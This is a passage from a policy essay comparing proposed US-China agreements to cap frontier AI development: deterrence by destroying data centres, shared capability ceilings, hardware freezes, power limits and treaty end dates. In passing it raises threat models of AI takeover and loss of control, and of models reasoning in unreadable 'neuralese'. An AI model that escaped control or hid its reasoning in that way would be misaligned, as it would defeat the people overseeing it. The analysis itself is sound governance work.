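Davidson worries most that a government might not use MACD even if it could. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia. By the same reasoning, if the United States broke the deal, China wouldn't destroy American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's.

Suppose the United States starts an intelligence explosion. If China responds by destroying the American data centres, it will lose its own too, which will immediately hurt its citizens and companies. If it joins the race instead, it keeps its economy and still has some chance of winning. Davidson thinks China might well choose to race.

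Plan A's division of computing power makes that choice more likely. In 2040 the United States would have less than twice China's computing power, but it would have 80% of the world's total in cold storage, compared with China's 8%. If China used MACD, it would turn a manageable disadvantage into a tenfold one. The United States would improve its relative position by doing so, which might make its threat more believable than China's.

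Suppose a disaster, meaning conquest by the rival or the rival losing control of its AI, would do a country 100 units of harm. Let p be the chance of disaster if the country doesn't use MACD, s the chance that using it would prevent the disaster, and L the harm from losing its own data centres and factories. Using MACD is worthwhile only if s × p × 100 is greater than L.

| Cost of losing the data centres and factories (L) | Chance that MACD prevents disaster (s) | The victim uses MACD if the chance of disaster (p) is above |
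|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 6% |
| 40 | 90% | 44% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% |
| 60 | 50% | Never |

L would grow as the economy came to depend more on AI, which Kokotajlo expects. Slow detection would lower s, because the rival would have more time to save its work elsewhere. The threat could therefore become less believable during the years at the ceiling, while the growing stock of chips made a breach more dangerous. If governments recognised the greater danger, p would also rise, which would partly offset these effects.

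A government would face intense political pressure not to act. Davidson points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of the economy. A new president might also be less worried about AI than the one who signed the deal. A government that spent several days deciding could lose its chance to act.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments might be "too chicken" to destroy the data centres. In his example, researchers make real progress on alignment, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are only partly convinced, but they don't want to wreck the world economy to prevent something they think will probably turn out fine. The United States bets that they won't carry out their threats and goes ahead.

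He thinks this would still be better than no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study AI and outsiders would have been able to criticise the American safety case. The other countries would have destroyed the data centres if they had thought that disaster or American conquest was likely, so their decision not to would be some evidence that the risk was low.

That reasoning depends on governments judging the risk correctly. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The reasoning also assumes that governments hold back because they think the risk is low. In Davidson's example, the victim may believe the risk is high and still race, because destroying both economies would leave it further behind.

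However, a threat can deter even if it isn't certain to be carried out. Suppose a government values staying at the ceiling at 8, a successful dash for superintelligence at 12, and losing its data centres at 0. It does better to stay at the ceiling if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will destroy them in response to a dash. If it values a successful dash at 40, the chance has to be above 80%. MACD could therefore restrain a government that was only mildly tempted, but the threat would need to be much more believable to restrain one that expected superintelligence to bring victory.

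Davidson suggests that, as the danger grows, governments let very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat much more believable and save the days that leaders might spend deliberating. But no person would be there to question a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and both governments would have to trust the AIs to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, which human experts might be unable to do.

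The dispute over MAIM is similar. MIRI argues that the enormous stakes and the uncertainty about AI would make each side's calculations volatile, and that MAIM's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. MIRI agrees that a state can't be expected to sit idle while its rival builds superintelligence. Since both critics and supporters expect countries to consider sabotage, MAIM is fairly convincing as a prediction of what a frightened government might do. It is less convincing as a way to keep both countries below the line, because sabotage might fail or start a war.

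### Using the threat for other purposes

A government could also destroy its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. 1a3orn imagines that China depends less on AI chips than the United States does. China might then sign the deal, destroy both countries' computing power and gain an advantage over the United States. For illustration, suppose the two economies are the same size and the loss cuts American output by half and Chinese output by a third. China's economy would be a third larger than America's. American officials who expected this might refuse to sign.

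Chinese officials might similarly worry that an unstable American president would use the kill switch on impulse, since it would be quick and bloodless. Both countries already face a vague and uncertain danger from AI. Signing would add a definite one, because their greatest rival could cripple their economy whenever it was willing to accept the consequences.

According to 1a3orn, the lack of a clear warning signal makes this worse. If leaders think their rival will struggle to recognise an intelligence explosion, they should expect that rival to be less likely to use MACD for its intended purpose. Any use would then be more likely to result from some other dispute.

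Kokotajlo argues that using MACD should severely harm the country that uses it. He doesn't want governments destroying each other's chips over a tariff, or Washington gaining a veto over every Chinese AI project it dislikes. In smaller disputes, governments would use ordinary pressure, such as trade restrictions or a threat to exclude a country from the Olympics. They would destroy data centres only to stop something they feared more than the harm to themselves.

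But the same large loss that discourages misuse also makes a government hesitate over a real breach. In the table, a government that would lose only 5 might destroy the data centres over a 6% risk, while one that would lose 40 would wait until the risk reached at least 44%. Plan A's designers need a loss in between, and it would change every year as both economies grew. Withholding the coded message from only some chips might give governments a milder option, but they would still need to agree on when to use it.

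The prospect of losing their own data centres also deters leaders less during a war. Leaders who wouldn't sacrifice them over a tariff might do so in a war over Taiwan if they thought their enemy would lose more. Kokotajlo lists a war over Taiwan among the events that could break the deal, and he would rather see both countries lose their new chips than use them to race for superintelligence while fighting. He hopes destroying the chips would give the two governments a way out of a world war, but acknowledges it could also start one.

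## Which kinds of ceiling would weaken the pull towards the line?

Threats may fail, so negotiators would do better to choose a ceiling that depends less on them. Ceilings differ in how much a country gains by being right at the limit rather than some way below it. Part of the gain comes from using the best AI the agreement permits while it holds. The rest is insurance against the agreement failing, since the country closest to superintelligence would then start ahead.

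Suppose the final year of permitted progress is worth u to a country while the agreement holds, and h as a head start if the agreement collapses. If the probability of collapse is f, reaching the limit is worth about u + f × h. If u is 5, h is 50 and f is 20%, the total is 15, and two thirds of that is insurance against collapse. A better-designed ceiling would lower at least one of u, f and h.

### A low limit with a wide margin

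MIRI's draft treaty would make it unattractive to train a new model right at its limit of 10^24 FLOP. Many companies had already trained models above that limit, and the treaty would let them keep running those models. A new model trained at the limit would probably be weaker than the best of them.

Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, and they want to stop well before anyone trains an AI that can do AI research.

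That margin has shrunk since they wrote, because AI models now speed up research considerably, as METR found at Anthropic. If the draft took effect now, both countries would keep such models. Companies would also have a strong reason to train the best model they could before the treaty began, since nobody could legally catch up afterwards. Most of the race might then happen before the signing date instead of below the line.

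Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their draft agreement leaves too many AI chips in place. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and to prevent a breach they rely on inspections and governments' willingness to enforce the rules.

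They acknowledge that the draft gives up useful AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and might expose secrets to inspectors. They also say it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could keep their better models while the treaty lasted, but they could no longer use their larger supply of chips to pull further ahead.

The main objection is that governments might not keep making this sacrifice for decades. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, Plan A's designers reject a permanent pause because they expect it to fall apart within years or decades, and because the longer it lasts, the more time a secret project has to succeed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

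The MIRI Technical Governance Team designed its proposed agreement to make leaving unattractive. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for useful work. A country that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its own large clusters. If it then raced for superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks and finally seize its hardware. This might work well against a small country, but if the United States or China refused to disable its clusters, the others would again have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

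### A ceiling that both countries raise

Plan A makes reaching the line first less useful. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate and their companies publish their methods, so neither gains much by reaching each new level a few weeks before the other. They also give up less than they would under a freeze, so in Fudenberg and Koh's model weaker penalties are enough to deter them from breaking the limit.

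But a country that stopped well below the ceiling would miss most of the growth the plan allows, so both the US and China would go right up to it. They would then have enough unused computing power to go past it very quickly.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the agreement is to fail. The blogger Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's designers see about a 48% chance of it collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or 6.3% a year if the risk is the same each year. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile only if its chance of collapse was below 11%, or below 53% for someone who saw a 50% risk of catastrophe without a pause. If serious impairment would be about as bad as collapse, Plan A makes sense mainly to people who are already very pessimistic about AI.

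The plan's designers have since suggested a rule that would make the newest AI less useful for getting ahead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old model could handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest one could (2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7). A company could sell a stronger model immediately but would have to wait to use it to build the next one.

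The delay has the most effect when progress is fast, which is when it is most needed. Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research, though the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to. The rule would barely lengthen breakout time, because a company that decided to break it could start using its newest model the same day.

Another option in the same proposal is to limit the computing power used for research. For example, companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed share would slow progress most at low levels of capability, but extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion.

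### Freezing the hardware instead

Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests reversing Plan A. Governments would ban new computing power and new chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, the result would be less dangerous, because neither country would have spent ten years building data centres that could suddenly power an intelligence explosion.

Some overhang would remain, because a country could switch its existing chips from serving customers to research. If research had been using 30% of the chips and the country switched over all the rest, the AI Futures Project's rule for how computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion implies that one that would have taken a year would take about five months, compared with 14 hours under Plan A in 2040.

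The main drawback is that safety work would be harder. To get the same ability from fewer chips, companies might need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Davidson thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe. Under Plan A, they would have highly capable, readable AIs to help, while under his alternative they would start with weaker ones but have less to fear if the pause broke down.

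Software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so a secret project might benefit from every software advance. Davidson suggests improving security and favouring methods that work only on a very large scale. Companies could also design chips and software together, so that the best software runs badly on anyone else's chips.

He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but thinks governments should start with software because they could change their minds. If neuralese proved too dangerous, they could build more data centres, although this would take time. If they started with hardware and found that they couldn't reliably detect a breach, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, and many people would resist.

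This option can be very valuable. Suppose that starting with hardware leads to a 10% risk of catastrophe if governments can detect and stop a breach, and 40% if they can't. Starting with software, and switching to hardware if monitoring works, leads to risks of 12% and 20% in the same two cases. Hardware would then be the better start only if the chance that monitoring fails is below 9%.

However, software advances can't be fully reversed either. Governments can stop using an algorithm, but its inventors and anyone who stole it will still know it. If leaks raised the 20% risk in the example to 35%, it would be better to start with hardware as long as the chance of monitoring failure was below 29%.

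Davidson's alternative also depends on software improving slowly. At the historical rate of threefold a year, ten years of progress would have the same effect as multiplying computing power by almost 60,000 (3^10 = 59,049). Somebody would have to slow that progress, but inspectors can count factories much more easily than they can judge research. With hardware fixed, the two countries would compete mainly through software, and either could get closer to superintelligence even if every chip were accounted for.

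### Counting gigawatts

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a Continuations post by the investor Albert Wenger, proposes a simpler ceiling, under which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. Wenger thinks AI will need enormously more computing power to improve itself, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay.

His main argument is that inspectors could check it. Very large data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, which makes them easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. Governments could declare them as they declare nuclear sites, account for chips as they account for uranium, and allow inspections at short notice. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so tracking chips could be easier than tracking uranium.

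Wenger also expects the limit to have economic benefits. He says businesses are years away from making full use of the AI they already have, so each company races mainly because its competitors do. A shared limit would let revenue catch up with investment. It would also give China time to build up demand at home and the United States time to fix its electricity supply. He accepts that share prices would probably fall, but thinks a fall now would be better than a larger one after companies had borrowed more.

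The weakness of a limit on electricity is that watts don't measure computing power. If the work chips do per watt doubled every two years, a country that replaced its old chips could have 32 times as much computing power after ten years without using more electricity. The chip accounting that Wenger proposes could reveal this growth, but only a limit on the chips themselves would prevent it.

Existing data centres might also be enough for a dash. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its cooling, one gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s, which could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour. Software progress might also keep accelerating without new data centres once AI took over the research. Wenger's limit would then slow the approach to an intelligence explosion but might not prevent one.

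A power limit sets no capability line for countries to stay just below. The US and China would compete to get the most from each gigawatt, which would favour whichever had the more efficient chips. This could be a problem for China, whose abundant electricity would matter less and whose companies can't freely buy the best American chips. Wenger would let other countries build more because they are far behind, so some of the growth would move to them.

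### Who would have to accept second place?

All four designs also divide the benefits of AI between two rivals, and agreeing on that division may be harder than settling the technical questions. The draft treaty would let American companies keep the better models. A hardware freeze would preserve America's lead in computing power, which Davidson's essay puts at about ten to one. Plan A would cut that lead to less than two to one by 2040 and make every algorithm public.

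Friedman argues that Washington would reject a deal that let China catch up, and that Beijing would reject one that preserved the American lead, seeing it as containment. Better inspections wouldn't help, because they show whether a country is keeping an agreement but give it no reason to want one.

Officials and commentators in both countries have already taken these positions. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that both governments dismissed the idea of a slowdown before the September summit. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". In the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to hold China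 back. It also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium.

Chinese state media have an interest in presenting American proposals this way, but some American supporters of a slowdown do want to keep the lead. Anthropic has argued that export controls defend the American advantage, and that a shortage of computing power keeps Chinese laboratories from catching up.

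Davidson has the opposite worry, that China would be in a much stronger position than it is today if Plan A collapsed. Even if both countries destroyed their new data centres, China would keep what it had learned and its industrial strength. He fears that a decisive Chinese victory could lead to a single global dictator. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise this risk. But he would like a version that did more to preserve the current balance of power.

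Friedman is right that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what, but a large enough danger can make a deal possible. Suppose the two countries are dividing benefits worth 100. The United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race for them, and China thinks it has a 50% chance. If each expects to lose 10 from the dangers of racing, the United States won't accept less than 70 and China won't accept less than 40. These add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. If each expects to lose 20, they will accept as little as 60 and 30, so a deal is possible with 10 to spare.

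Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed two ways to reach a deal. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they suggested that both governments back one laboratory, which would be the best in the world, so that neither country would be in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to win a deal that binds both countries.

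A threat like this would work by worsening China's prospects if there is no deal. In the example where each country loses 10 by racing, suppose the threat cuts China's confidence of winning from 50% to 35%. China would then accept 25 instead of 40, the two demands would add up to 95, and a deal would be possible. But if the threat also made American leaders 15 points more confident, they would hold out for 85 and the total would be back at 110. Washington would have to use its stronger position to get an agreement instead of asking for more.

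China would also have to believe that the pressure would stop once it signed. The most obvious form of pressure is restricting the supply of advanced chips, as the United States has done since 2022. If those restrictions would continue whether or not China signed, they would give it no reason to sign. China could also retaliate by restricting the rare earths and other metals it controls, which would reduce what the United States could expect to gain from a race.

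Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to learn from by training on their outputs. The United States could slow down without losing much of its lead if Chinese progress depends mainly on American models, but it could quite soon lose its lead of two to seven months if Chinese companies now make most of their own advances. The policy would be safest if the United States could reverse it quickly.

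### When everyone knows the end date

A temporary agreement is easier to accept than a permanent one, especially for the country that is behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how a limit on training compute might end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

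Finke recommends a five-year term. A new organisation, set up at the start, would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, and the member countries would have to agree to them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the limit for two more or let it end. If extraordinary events occurred, a country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice.

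Finke would postpone the conditions for lifting the limit because nobody can yet say what would make further development safe. The members of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the details until later, committing to research first and agreeing on specific limits afterwards. AI moves too fast to delay the limit itself, so Finke would impose it immediately.

He also warns about fixed end dates. If AI developers are confident that an agreement won't be renewed, they can spend its last years preparing to race. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the interwar naval limits expired, using designs it had prepared while they were still in force. A fixed end date would also give companies and other groups an obvious moment to lobby governments over renewal.

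An approaching end date also weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 a year to each country, a secret head start is worth 25, and a country caught cheating loses the rest of the agreement. At the start of a five-year term, a country that cheated would risk losing 50. Once less than two and a half years remained, it would risk less than 25, so the head start would be worth more than the possible loss. A rival that foresaw this would expect the agreement to end at the halfway point. It would then have only two and a half years of benefits to lose, and would be tempted to cheat from the first day.

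The prospect of renewal does much to discourage cheating. If both countries see an 80% chance of a two-year extension, which would be worth 20, a country that cheats also risks losing 16 in expected benefits. Cheating is then worthwhile only in the last eleven months. But renewal can't stop legal preparations, such as buying chips, hiring researchers and planning the next training run.

Finke would reduce the problem by raising the limit in small steps instead of removing it all at once, because each step would give countries less to prepare for. Making the lifting of the limit depend on conditions based on safety research would avoid a fixed date, but companies that wanted it lifted would work to meet the letter of the conditions. A country that wanted to keep the limit could delay its approval, or even cause incidents that made AI look dangerous.

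The notice period for leaving has to suit the ceiling. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has needed to build a frontier data centre, so members could stay ahead of an outsider that had just started building one. Four months would suit a hardware freeze or the draft treaty's low limit better than Plan A. At Plan A's ceiling, a country that gave four months' notice would give its rival a reason to dash past the ceiling that day.

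The table compares the four designs. The breakout times are rough estimates, and the first depends heavily on how much AI research today's models can do.

| Design | Breakout time | What inspectors can measure | Main cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low training limit (MIRI's draft) | Long if existing models can't automate research, otherwise much shorter | Chips and training runs well, research poorly | Decades without better general-purpose AI | Whoever has the best models when it starts |
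| Ceiling raised together (Plan A) | About 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040, if Davidson's estimates are right | Chips well, but dangerous methods only by judgement | A very fast explosion if the deal fails | China, which catches up in computing power and algorithms |
| Frozen hardware, slow software (Davidson) | Probably months at first, less as software improves | New factories and data centres well, software poorly | Harder safety work and easier leaks | The United States, unless China overtakes it in software |
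| Limit on new data-centre power (Wenger) | Uncertain, because existing data centres may be enough | Large sites very well, their computing power less well | Slower expansion and a likely fall in share prices | Countries with efficient chips, and latecomers allowed to build more |
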